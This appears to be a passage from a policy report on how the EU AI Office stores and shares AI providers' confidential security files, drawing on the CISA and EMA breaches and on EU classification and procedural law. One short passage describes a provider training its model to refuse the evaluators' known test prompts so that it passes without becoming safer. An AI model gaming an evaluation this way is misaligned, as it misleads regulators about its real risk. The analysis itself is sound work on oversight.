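An attacker would not necessarily start with the Commission. One with a well-placed agent inside the provider would gain little from the file, because the agent can report security changes as they happen and may be able to copy the weights directly. The Commission's copy adds the most risk when the provider is hard to penetrate and the Commission is comparatively easy.

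### The US chemical plants

Intruders have already broken into regulators' systems that held companies' confidential files. The files most similar in content to the AI Office's came from chemical plants in the United States, whose owners had to describe their defences and weaknesses to the government.

They did so through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, part of an anti-terrorism programme run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA. In the letter that CISA (2024) sent to companies on 20 June 2024, it dated the intrusion to 23–26 January of that year. The intruder broke into a device made by the software company Ivanti, installed a program for running commands remotely and used it several times over two days. The files potentially exposed were:

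- surveys of the dangerous chemicals at each site and how the site stored them
- assessments of each plant's vulnerabilities, such as a lack of training
- plans setting out each plant's existing and planned security measures
- personal details of people whom the government had checked for links to terrorism
- names and business contact details of the tool's users

By December 2020 CISA had received chemical surveys from more than 42,000 facilities, and the warning covered material submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. Much of the older material could still have been useful, because a chemical plant's layout changes more slowly than an AI company's network.

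CISA found no evidence that the intruder took any data or got beyond the Ivanti device. It had encrypted everything in the tool with 256-bit AES, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. If CISA was right, any files the intruder copied would have been unreadable.

Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, told companies in a July webinar, "We hope that our security measures worked", according to The Washington Times (2024). She added that CISA had no evidence that they had failed. She left companies to judge the risk for themselves and said that the agency had no plans to publish anything further. CISA had not publicly named the attacker or reported any harm to a plant from the intrusion.

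The companies also waited a long time for the details. According to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, CISA confirmed in March that it had taken two systems offline after an intrusion. The letter explaining which files might be affected came three months later. An AI provider in the same position could spend five months relying on defences that a spy had already read about.

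### The European Medicines Agency

In 2020, intruders took companies' files from an EU regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines at the time.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) discovered the breach when an employee appeared to be logging in at unusual times, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). Hackers were using the employee's account and had got around its two-step login. EMA traced the breach to one IT application, where the hackers mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines and opened documents belonging to other organisations.

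The vaccine makers lost control of their documents without a breach of their own systems. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), dated 9 December, confirmed that intruders had accessed documents from its joint vaccine application with Pfizer, but said that neither company's systems had been breached in connection with the incident. BioNTech had learned of the theft from EMA that day. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reported that Moderna also acknowledged that intruders had accessed documents from its application.

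The intruders' identity is less certain. Reuters (2021) relayed a report in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, based on unnamed sources close to the investigation, that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies had both attacked EMA. According to Engadget's summary of the newspaper's report, the Russians had access for more than a month and wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and how much.

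Some of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021, including confidential emails from November about the evaluation of the vaccines. EMA said the perpetrators had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later, EMA clarified that the individual emails were genuine. The perpetrators had selected messages from different people, combined them and added titles.

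A Dutch government analysis from that month, *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, put the leak at about 20 documents and 900 pages. It found no sign yet that the leak had reduced trust in vaccines in the Netherlands, where willingness to be vaccinated was rising, but said it was too early to rule out an effect. EMA said the attack had not delayed its work on the vaccines. Its public updates did not report that anyone had later used the stolen files to break into a company.

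The theft of vaccine documents from an EU body is good evidence that intruders can take companies' secrets without breaching the companies' own systems. It is weaker evidence that stolen documents help intruders break in elsewhere, because the vaccine documents were valuable in themselves and the intruders didn't need a second break-in. A thief with an AI provider's security file would still have to steal the model, but could do some damage without it by publishing selected pages to embarrass the provider or the Commission.

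## Which EU secrecy rules cover a provider's file

EU law has three sets of secrecy rules that could protect a provider's security file. Professional secrecy forbids officials from disclosing confidential information they learn at work. The rules on sensitive non-classified information govern how the Commission handles a document, including who may open it and which computers may hold it. The rules on EU classified information (EUCI) are the strictest, requiring vetted readers, approved encryption and guarded rooms.

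Professional secrecy covers a provider's file automatically, which also places the file in the sensitive non-classified category. The file becomes EUCI only if someone with the authority to classify it does so. A company cannot classify its Model Report by stamping it "confidential", because EU CONFIDENTIAL is a formal classification level and the stamp shows only that the company regards the contents as secret.

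### Professional secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids EU officials, other staff and committee members from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies. The duty continues after a person leaves, so it would still bind an AI Office engineer whose one-year contract had ended.

In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's Court of First Instance set three conditions for professional secrecy, which the Treaty does not define any further. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm to whoever supplied it or to someone else, and the interests at stake must objectively deserve protection. A description of an unfixed flaw in a company's security would meet all three conditions.

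If the Commission breaks this duty, it may have to pay compensation. In 1985 the Court of Justice held it liable for half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had informed on his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The company had identified him from documents that the Commission passed on. Compensation would be less useful to an AI company whose model weights had been stolen, and the company would have to prove that the thief had used the Commission's copy of its file. A court might also be more lenient about a spy's break-in than it was in the Adams case, where the Commission handed over the documents itself.

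The AI Act's *Article 78* requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to keep information confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, with an exception for cases such as whistleblowing and journalism. It separately lists "public and national security interests" as interests to protect. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

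Article 78 also gives the authorities three practical duties:

- to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers
- to protect that data with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures"
- to delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it

The limit on requests clearly applies when the Office sends a provider formal questions. It is less clear whether the limit applies to a Model Report, which a signatory sends because the Code of Practice calls for one. The Office could argue that it never requested the contents. A signatory could reply that the Commission endorsed the Code and cannot use it to collect more than the Act allows.

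Article 78's duty to protect the data is as vague as Article 55 about what counts as "adequate". It does not require the Commission to set a Security Goal for the systems that hold a signatory's report, so a company that aims to keep state attackers out of its own systems has no assurance that the Commission aims to do the same.

Deletion may be the most useful of the three duties against espionage, since nobody can steal a file from the Commission once it has been deleted. CISA still held chemical plants' files from 2007 when an intruder got into its system in 2024. Article 78 sets no time limit, but on a strict reading, the Office should delete the description of a flaw once the provider has fixed it and the Office has finished checking. The Office could still have good reasons to keep old reports, such as to see what a company has changed or to prove an earlier infringement.

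The AI Act gives stronger protection to some public authorities' files. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation must stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the appropriate security clearance may see it. Article 78 does not extend either protection to developers of general-purpose models, even though a description of how a company guards its weights could be as useful to a hostile state as the documentation of a border-control system.

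### Sensitive non-classified information

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015) sets out the European Commission's general security rules. It defines sensitive non-classified information as anything the Commission must protect because of a legal obligation or because the information is sensitive. The definition expressly includes information covered by Article 339, so a provider's security file belongs in this category even if no one has marked it.

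Only people with a "need-to-know" may receive such information, so working for the AI Office is not enough. An official who reviews a model's copyright policy has no obvious need to know where its weights are stored. The decision also requires rules on handling and storage. Anyone who loses or leaks information that those rules identify as sensitive may face disciplinary action, and a member state can prosecute if its own law allows.

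The marking is less automatic, because the Commission has to mark a document only "when deemed necessary" to protect its confidentiality. The head of its human resources and security department approves the instructions that go with the marking. Two equally sensitive provider files could therefore carry different markings, or one could carry none.

The European Labour Authority, a small EU agency, uses such a marking. Under its standard instructions (ELA, 2024), staff must mark sensitive documents SENSITIVE and may not use any other security marking. Only recipients who need the document for official purposes may have access to it. These rules do not bind the AI Office, but they rest on the same ideas of need-to-know and professional secrecy.

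It is unclear whether the AI Office has published a handling level for Model Reports. Article 78 does not set one, and Decision 2015/443 leaves the marking to the Commission's judgement. The Office may have internal instructions, and it could reasonably keep some of them private, such as server names. Publishing the handling level would reveal little to a spy, and it would let providers know what protection to expect before they decide how much detail to write down.

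People do not need a security clearance to handle sensitive non-classified information. However, Decision 2015/443 allows the Commission's authorised security staff to check the background of anyone whose access to information might pose a threat, using any source available to the Commission, including personnel files. These checks are optional and are not the same as an investigation by a national security service.

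### The systems that hold unclassified files

A need-to-know rule can stop staff from opening files out of curiosity, but it won't stop a hacker who has taken over a staff member's account. Protection against hackers depends on the Commission's computer security, which two further laws govern.

Decision 2017/46 replaced the European Commission's 2006 rules on the security of its IT systems. The decision divides responsibility between two kinds of official. A data owner determines how sensitive the data is and what protection it needs. A system owner assesses the risks to the system that holds the data, writes a security plan and puts the necessary measures in place. The data owner for a provider's file would presumably be someone in DG CONNECT, the department that includes the AI Office.

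This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on the data owner recognising what the file contains. A Model Report is mostly about evaluations and risk, and the security chapter may be a small part of a long document. If the data owner treats the whole report as ordinary compliance paperwork, the system owner will probably give it only ordinary protection.

Regulation 2023/2841 applies to all EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The European Parliament passed it by 557 votes to 0, according to the European Parliament's *High common level of cybersecurity at the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*. Each body had to meet a series of deadlines, which the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) sets out:

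- by 8 April 2025, a framework for managing cybersecurity risk
- by 8 July 2025, an assessment of how mature its cybersecurity was
- by 8 September 2025, suitable measures against the risks it had found
- by 8 January 2026, a cybersecurity plan approved by its management

The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board, which oversees the regulation, reported that every body had met all three of the 2025 deadlines. This is better evidence of planning than of security, because only the September deadline required the bodies to put defences in place, and they did not have to report specifically to the Board on it. The assessments due in July used one model, the Essential Eight, which proved awkward for institutions with very different systems. The Board also cited an estimate that the EU institutions would need about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027, and conceded that this might be hard to achieve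 soon.

The regulation requires the Commission to take measures in proportion to the risk, but not to be able to withstand a particular class of attacker. How well a provider's file is protected therefore depends, again, on whether someone has correctly judged how attractive the data is. A body that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, but that warning does not go to a company whose files were on the system.

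The Commission issued its first two-yearly report on the regulation on 1 December 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Primer informe bienal ciberseguridad en las instituciones europeas* (2026).

Regulation 2023/2841 does not cover EU classified information (EUCI), which falls under separate, stricter rules. The Council of the EU (2022) recorded during the negotiations that it had excluded classified information on the advice of its security committee.

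### EU classified information

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets the rules for EU classified information (EUCI), which it defines by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could do to the EU or to one or more member states. Harm to a company counts only if it also harms the EU or a member state. The classification level depends on how serious the harm could be.

| Level | What disclosure could do to the EU or a member state | Who may read it | Where paper copies belong |
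|---|---|---|---|
| EU TOP SECRET | Cause "exceptionally grave prejudice" to essential interests | People cleared to this level | A Secured Area accredited for this level, with guards or an alarm |
| EU SECRET | Seriously harm essential interests | People cleared to this level | A security container or strong room in a Secured Area |
| EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm essential interests | People cleared to this level | A security container or strong room in a Secured Area |
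| EU RESTRICTED | Be disadvantageous to their interests | Anyone with a need-to-know who has had a security briefing | Locked office furniture in a controlled area |

The rules change most between RESTRICTED and CONFIDENTIAL. To read information classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher, a person needs a security authorisation from the Commission, which depends on an investigation by their own country into their loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. An authorisation lasts up to five years. The Commission can grant a temporary one for up to six months while the investigation continues, except for TOP SECRET.

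A Secured Area has a protected perimeter and a check on everyone who enters and leaves. Only people with both clearance and specific permission can enter without an escort. A registry also records each document classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher when it arrives in or leaves a department, so investigators of a leak would know which departments to look at first.

A Model Report is unlikely to spend much time on paper, so the rules for electronic files matter more. Before anyone uses a computer system for EUCI, the European Commission must accredit it, or formally approve it for information up to a given level. At CONFIDENTIAL and above, the system also needs protection against eavesdroppers who reconstruct data from its faint electromagnetic signals. Staff who send EUCI outside a protected area must normally send it electronically, using approved encryption products.

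These requirements would hinder someone attacking over the internet more than the locked cabinet would. An intruder who had taken over an AI Office employee's normal email account should not find classified files there. But an employee could still break the rules by copying a passage into an email, and the classification would not stop the intruder from reading it.

The originator, the authority that created the information or brought it into the EU's institutions, sets the classification level. The European Commission limits this role to EU institutions and bodies, member states, other countries and international organisations. This excludes private companies, so a provider cannot classify its own Model Report as EUCI, however damaging a leak would be.

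### Classifying an unfixed weakness

Suppose an American provider sends the AI Office a Model Report on its newest model. In it, the provider discloses that engineers can use the company's ordinary office network to reach the servers that store the weights, and that separating the servers from that network will take nine months. This example is invented, but a provider could easily write such a passage to meet the Code's requirement to describe planned security measures.

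The passage is covered by professional secrecy and is therefore sensitive non-classified information. The Commission must limit access to people with a need to know, and should mark the passage because a leak would pose an obvious risk. These rules apply whether or not the provider is European. Most of the report needs no further protection.

Whether the passage qualifies as EU classified information (EUCI) depends on who would be harmed if a spy read it. The immediate victim would be a private company outside the EU. If a competitor used the passage to steal the model's weights and offer a cheaper chatbot, the provider's shareholders would lose money, but the EU's essential interests would hardly be affected, and European customers might benefit from the lower price.

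The argument for classification is that a thief could use the stolen model for more than commercial competition. A hostile state, for example, could use it in cyberattacks on European hospitals or power companies. A leak from Brussels would also make other providers less willing to cooperate and might damage relations with the United States.

The passage seems to comfortably meet the test for RESTRICTED, which is that disclosure could be disadvantageous to the EU's interests. People in Europe would come to harm only if the theft of the file led to a theft of the weights within nine months and the thief then used the model in a way that the public version did not already allow. But the classification rules cover harm that disclosure could cause, even if that harm is unlikely.

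CONFIDENTIAL is harder to justify because disclosure must be capable of harming essential interests. Whether it meets that test probably depends on the model. If the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the theft of its weights could plausibly harm a member state's security, and a nine-month gap in their protection would justify CONFIDENTIAL. The gap would not justify it if the company has already released a better model or anyone can download a similar one. SECRET requires serious harm, which is hard to attribute to one weakness at one company.

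A reasonable objection to classifying any of this material is that banks, power companies and chemical plants also tell regulators about weaknesses that could harm the public, and a test that covered every such disclosure would put too many documents in the Commission's secured areas. The objection is convincing for whole Model Reports, but weaker for a single passage that would show a capable attacker where to go next.

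When officials combine information from several sources, the European Commission requires a fresh review of the result's classification level, because the whole may be more sensitive than its parts. For example, an internal table comparing the weaknesses of five leading providers would help a spy choose a target, so it could warrant CONFIDENTIAL even if each company's entry was only RESTRICTED.

The provider could ask for a classification, but the Commission would decide. It is also somewhat unclear whether the Commission counts as the originator of a document that a company wrote. The definition of originator includes the authority that introduces information into the EU's institutions, which probably covers a report the company sends because of the Commission's rules. The Commission would clearly be the originator of its own assessment of the weakness, since its officials would have written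 it.

A government could also be the originator. If France were to classify details of the French provider Mistral AI's defences and pass them to the Commission, the Commission would have to protect them at the equivalent EU level. The United States could in principle classify the American company's passage, and the company might then be able to redact it under the Code's national security exception. If it did, the Office would never receive the passage.

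Classification by the Commission would also do little to protect the provider's own copy, which would stay on the provider's systems under the provider's rules. Classification is meant to stop the Commission's copy from being the easier one to steal.

### What classification would cost

Classifying the passage as RESTRICTED would be a moderate burden. Officials would need a briefing and an accredited system but no clearance, so the Office could let the same people keep reading it. The extra protection would work mainly against hackers. It would do much less against someone who had joined the Office to spy, because nobody would have checked that person's background unless the Commission had chosen to.

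Classifying the passage as CONFIDENTIAL would deal with that risk better but would slow the work down. Every evaluator assigned to the passage would need an authorisation, which depends on an investigation by the evaluator's home country. A wait of several months would take up much of a one-year contract. The six-month temporary authorisation would help, but it still requires preliminary checks and consultation with the national authority.

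Outside experts would be harder to use. If the AI Office hired a security firm to judge whether the weakness was serious, the European Commission would treat the work as a classified contract, subject to the Commission's minimum standards of industrial security. At CONFIDENTIAL or above, the firm would generally need security clearances for both its premises and its staff. A small group of academics might have neither clearance, even if they understood AI hardware better than anyone else.

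The rules could keep the provider's engineers out of a meeting about their own system. External participants must show proof of their security clearance at any Commission meeting that discusses information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, and the engineers who found the weakness might not have clearance. The Commission could perhaps avoid this by letting them present what they already know before its officials discuss the classified assessment without them.

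Another drawback would be that the provider might not learn of a theft. If EUCI is compromised, the Commission must take appropriate steps to inform the originator. But if the Commission itself were the originator, that rule would not guarantee a warning to the company, the only party able to close the security gap. Article 78 does not expressly require a warning either. The Commission would have every reason to tell the company, and it could easily promise in writing to do so within a day or two.

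Much of this burden is avoidable because the rules allow parts of a document to have different classification levels. The provider could put the weakness in a one-page annex, and the Commission could classify only that page. The rest of the Model Report would remain sensitive non-classified information, which uncleared staff and outside experts could read if they needed to.

The Commission could also set an end to the classification in advance, since a document's originator can name a date or event after which it is no longer classified. The obvious event here would be proof that the company had separated its networks. The Office might then be able to delete the annex under Article 78 anyway.

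In the invented case, a separate annex classified CONFIDENTIAL seems right if the model is among the most capable and the weakness would let an attacker reach its weights. RESTRICTED would be enough for a less capable model. If the Office cannot find enough staff cleared for CONFIDENTIAL, it would do better to inspect the weakness at the company than to store a full description under weaker protection.

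### The proposed information security regulation

The European Commission proposed common information security rules for all EU institutions in March 2022 (COM(2022) 119). The rules would create three levels of non-classified information, called public use, normal and sensitive non-classified. Every institution would need its own security authority and a process for managing risks to its information.

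Under the proposal, whether a Model Report should be EUCI would still depend on the harm a leak could do. The proposal could make the handling of sensitive files more consistent if the AI Office shared them with another EU body. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022) also define "zero trust", a security approach that assumes there may be threats inside a network as well as outside it. A system designed this way would not give an intruder who had taken over one account access to every file.

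Negotiations were continuing in June 2026, more than four years after the proposal. BILL's *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*, an entry in a legislative tracker, lists the European Parliament as preparing its first-reading position. For a 29 June meeting of the security committee in the Council, which represents the member states, officials prepared a revised draft on computer systems that hold EUCI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that Germany, Luxembourg and the Commission had commented on earlier wording.

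Some of the disagreements are not public. Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Council for its 2026 working papers on the proposal. The Council released the others but initially withheld one from Romania, saying it had to protect ongoing decision-making.

Even a quick agreement would not help providers soon. According to BILL, the rules would start to apply about two years after they entered into force, and institutions would have three years to review their existing rules. If the EU adopted the regulation in early 2027, the AI Office would still rely on the 2015 and 2017 decisions until 2029.

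## Who may see the file once the Commission has it

EU secrecy rules limit a security file to people who need it for their work, but under EU law these can include outside experts, national authorities, foreign regulators and a competitor's lawyers. Each may keep a copy on a different computer system, which gives a thief more places to steal it from.

### How the file reaches the Commission

The Code of Practice calls for a "sufficiently secure channel" named by the AI Office. The Office chose EU SEND, a web platform for sending documents to the Commission. Providers must use it for Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that have not signed the Code must also use it to explain how they intend to comply with the AI Act.

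The Commission's competition department has used the platform since November 2023, and it was not built for AI companies. The European Commission's *EU SEND* lists the platform's main protections as encryption, a two-step login, a check that nobody has altered a file on the way, and a record of each transmission. These protect a report well against someone tapping the connection, but would not help much if an intruder had taken over the account that receives it.

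The Commission has approved EU SEND for sensitive non-classified information, according to the EDPS's *Exchange of Information via EU Send* (2025), a privacy notice from the EU institutions' data protection authority. That approval does not cover EU classified information. If a provider sent a one-page annex about an unfixed weakness through EU SEND and the Commission then classified it CONFIDENTIAL, the annex would already have passed through a system meant for less sensitive material. To avoid this, the Commission would have to arrange a more secure channel before the provider sent the annex.

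The Commission's IT department runs the platform, so its administrators may also see some information about a submission. In the EDPS's set-up, some administrators can see a message's sender, recipient and subject line during maintenance, but not its content. Messages stay on the platform for 12 weeks. The AI Office may use different settings, but a provider would still be wise to avoid subject lines such as "Theft of weights: initial report".

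Article 14 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 makes digital transmission the default for evaluations and fines. A company may use registered mail only in "exceptional circumstances" that make digital transmission "impossible or exceedingly difficult", and may deliver documents by hand only if mail is impractical as well. Fear of hackers does not obviously meet that test, so a company has no clear right to send its most sensitive pages on paper to keep them offline.

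An encrypted hard drive might get around this. The competition department accepts external drives for submissions over 4 gigabytes, and a drive carried by courier is arguably still a "digital means". The Commission can issue technical specifications for transmission, so it could settle the question without changing the law.

Article 14 also helps against impersonation. Documents sent digitally to or from the Commission must carry a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. A provider that received a demand without a valid signature would therefore have good reason to call the Commission before answering. Informal contact is less protected. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives providers an ordinary email address for contacting the Office about a new model with systemic risk.

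### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public tender or directly from the scientific panel, a group of specialists that advises the AI Office. An expert can be a firm, in which case several of its employees may need to read the file.

Article 3 of the regulation gives these experts the same duties of secrecy, protection and deletion as the Commission. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or access to them. The expert must maintain these protocols throughout the appointment, and the Commission may end it if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

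The regulation sets no minimum standard for the protocols. An expert who works on a locked-down laptop in a guarded office would pass the assessment, but so might a small consultancy with a sensible written policy. The provider may object that an expert lacks the required competence or independence, but the regulation does not expressly let it object to weak security. The provider could still raise security concerns informally, and the Commission would be unwise to ignore them.

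### Switching off the provider's logs

Companies log who connects to their systems, from where and what they do, so that the security team can spot an intruder. These logs would normally cover an evaluator with an account. But Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect "the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process".

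The Commission has a good reason for wanting this power. If a provider can read the questions evaluators use to test whether its model will help with a cyberattack, it can work out what they suspect and train the model to refuse those particular requests. The model would then pass the test without being any safer. Logs of the questions might also reveal that a whistleblower had told the Commission where to look.

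But the same logs could reveal a spy. Without them, if an intelligence service took over an evaluator's account, the provider would know that the account was in use but would have no record of what the intruder did. Odd login times gave away the intruders at the European Medicines Agency, and that kind of clue is lost when nobody keeps a log.

The Commission could keep its own record of its evaluators' activity, but the regulation does not require one. Such a record would be less useful if an intruder in the Commission's network could alter it.

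The power is narrower than the Commission first proposed. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" the logging. The final text lets the Commission make them only disable it, which should make the logging easier to restore.

The limit to what is "necessary" also allows a compromise. A provider could stop recording the evaluators' questions but still record the time and place of each login and the amount of data leaving the system. It could also keep a cap on that amount. The regulation forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, but evaluators who work on the provider's own machines don't need to download the weights.

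### National and foreign authorities

The AI Act gives national authorities a limited route to the file. An authority investigating a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, may ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model. The Office must supply what it considers relevant, subject to the Act's confidentiality rule. How a company guards its weights would rarely be relevant to such a case. National officials are more likely to see security details after a serious incident, because Article 55 requires providers to report these incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

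A company may trust the Commission but not a particular government. In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-36/92 P* (1994), the Dutch electricity company SEP had refused to give the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. The Commission would have had to pass a copy to the Dutch authorities, and the Dutch state part-owned Statoil's competitor Gasunie. SEP feared that Dutch officials would use what they read despite the secrecy rules.

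SEP lost, but the Court ruled that if a company objects that a document contains business secrets a national authority should not see, the Commission must hear the company and give a reasoned decision. It must then give the company a chance to go to court before passing on the document. This was a competition case, and the AI Act does not contain the same procedure, but the Court relied on a general principle protecting business secrets. An AI company could make a similar argument if a member state had invested in one of its rivals.

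National courts might also see the file. Under a later competition judgment, available on the free case-law archive BAILII, the Commission may give them confidential information, but it must take precautions and can refuse on legitimate grounds.

Article 78 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. It does not expressly require the Commission to ask the provider first. Details of an American provider's security weaknesses could therefore reach a regulator in a non-EU country where the provider has no office or lawyer. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has shared a security file in this way.

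### A rival's lawyers and experts

The Commission can also end up showing one provider's security details to people working for another. Suppose it is considering fining Alder, an invented company, for protecting its weights inadequately. To show what adequate protection looks like, it asks Alder's rival Birch to describe its defences. Birch sends 30 pages, which describe its alarm settings and a weakness that will take six months to fix, among other things. The Commission puts those pages in its file on Alder.

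Under Article 9, the Commission must warn Birch that others may gain access to the document. It may also ask Birch to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If Birch misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If Birch had submitted the document without a request, that would have counted under the regulation as agreeing to possible access.

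Alder cannot see any of the file until the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which formally state what Alder has allegedly done wrong. Alder's employees may then read the documents mentioned in the findings with Birch's secrets blacked out, so they would learn that Birch has alarms but not what triggers them.

Alder's outside advisers may normally see much more. Under Article 8(3), a limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts get all the documents on the file "without any redactions". They could read the alarm settings and learn about the unfixed weakness, even if the preliminary findings never mentioned Birch.

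The advisers must not be Alder's employees. They sign terms that forbid them from telling Alder what they have read or using it for anything except the case and related proceedings. An adviser who takes a job with Alder or another company in the same market within three years after the investigation ends must inform the Commission, but the regulation does not forbid the move.

Alder has a fair claim to this access. It could face a large fine because its security compares badly with Birch's, and it cannot contest the comparison if nobody on its side has seen the evidence. The evidence might show, for example, that an alarm system counted in Birch's favour has been switched off since March. The Commission uses similar arrangements, which lawyers call confidentiality rings, in competition cases.

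These rules were evidently written with commercial rivalry in mind. They should protect Birch's secrets reasonably well from Alder's engineers, but less well from a foreign intelligence service, which could steal them from Alder's law firm. Article 3 requires the Commission's own experts to have security protocols, but Article 8 does not expressly require the same of Alder's advisers, even though they may read the same document.

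The Commission can close most of this gap through the terms of disclosure. It may require the advisers to read some or all documents at its premises, where they could work on a computer with no internet connection. For Birch's 30 pages, that would be a small inconvenience and seems clearly justified.

Birch could also ask the Commission to withhold or redact the weakness even from the advisers. The Commission may do so in "exceptional circumstances", if the harm that Birch would "likely" suffer outweighs the document's importance to Alder's defence. Birch might struggle to show that a theft from the law firm was likely. Its stronger argument would be that Alder does not need the passage, because an unfixed weakness at Birch matters to the case only if the Commission presents Birch as a model of good security.

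The advisers have no general right to the Commission's internal documents. If the AI Office had drawn up a table comparing the weaknesses of every leading provider, it could normally withhold the table from them. The AI Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law, lets any EU citizen, resident or registered company ask for a document the Commission holds. Applicants do not have to give a reason, so a spy could apply through a front company. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend the deadline by another 15, as its reply to a request published by AsktheEU (2023) shows.

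The Commission would almost certainly refuse to release the sensitive parts of a Model Report. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also protect a company's commercial interests and the purpose of its own investigations, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It normally consults the company before releasing a document the company wrote. If the Commission had classified a passage as CONFIDENTIAL or higher, it could release that passage only with the originator's consent.

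A provider still cannot assume that everything it sends will remain secret. In *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Baumeister*, a case about a German investor who wanted to see a financial regulator's file, the EU's Court of Justice held that information in such a file is confidential only if it is not public and its release would probably harm the company, a third party or the system of supervision. The Court was interpreting a law on financial markets, but a description of an AI company's unfixed security weakness would easily pass the same test, while a paragraph confirming that the company uses encryption might not.

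The Commission may therefore have to release a report with only some passages blacked out, and it could make mistakes in the redaction. In January 2021 it published its vaccine contract with AstraZeneca in redacted form, and readers found some of the hidden text in the PDF's bookmarks. Even if the Commission were right to withhold documents, a list of them might reveal that a company had filed an incident report.

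### How many readers, and for how long

Nobody has published how many people have read a particular provider's file. The known limits give a rough idea of how widely the file could spread.

| Possible readers | Known number | When they may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the AI Office's two units for compliance and advanced risks | 71, with about 40 more posts planned across both | When their work requires it |
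| Members of the scientific panel | Up to 60 | When the Commission appoints them to an evaluation, or when the panel needs the information for its tasks |
| Other outside experts | No fixed limit | During an evaluation |
| National authorities | Authorities in 27 member states | When the law provides for an exchange |
| Regulators outside the EU | Depends on the agreements in force | When an exchange is necessary |
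| A rival's outside advisers | A "limited number" that the Commission accepts | After preliminary findings |

Most of these people will never see a given file. A report that leads to no investigation might have ten or twenty readers, including managers and the administrators of the systems that store it. An evaluation by an outside firm, followed by a case against a rival, could plausibly raise the total above fifty. These are guesses, and the AI Office could publish the real figures without revealing anything useful to a spy.

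A post from the Future of Life Institute supports expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the full team implementing the AI Act to 200. The Office collects the files in order to judge them, and more staff would help it do that better. How much they add to the espionage risk depends on whether the Office restricts each file to the few people working on it.

Old files add to the number of copies. The AI Act requires the Commission to delete data it no longer needs, but Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives it five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or another step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission could therefore argue that it needs to keep an old security description as evidence for a decade. That is reasonable when it suspects an infringement,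 but it would not justify keeping every provider's full file just in case.

### What a company can do if secrecy fails

A company has the best chance of protecting its file before the Commission discloses it. If the Commission decides during proceedings that it may release information the company considers confidential, it must tell the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a formal decision, and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The company can use that time to ask the EU courts to suspend the decision. This procedure does not protect against theft, because the company would get no warning.

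The main precedent for compensation is *Adams v Commission*, the case of the Hoffmann-La Roche informant Stanley Adams. When he wrote to the Commission in February 1973, Adams asked it to keep his name out of the matter. According to Fabri (2012), in *The Price of Whistle blowing*, the documents the Commission passed to Roche made him the company's main suspect, and a Commission official later confirmed his identity to Roche's lawyer.

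Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December 1974 and held him until 21 March 1975, according to *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee* (Donnez, 1980). His wife killed herself while he was in custody. A Swiss court then convicted him of economic espionage. The Commission made him a voluntary payment of £25,000 in 1980, according to a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, February 1984).

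In 1985 the Court found that the Commission had been careless with the documents. The Commission had also learned that the Swiss authorities might prosecute its informant, but had not tried to find him. The Court held that the Commission had a duty to take "every possible step" to warn him. This duty may be the most useful part of the judgment for an AI provider, because a company whose file had been stolen could argue from *Adams* that the Commission must warn it, even though the AI Act has no express rule requiring this.

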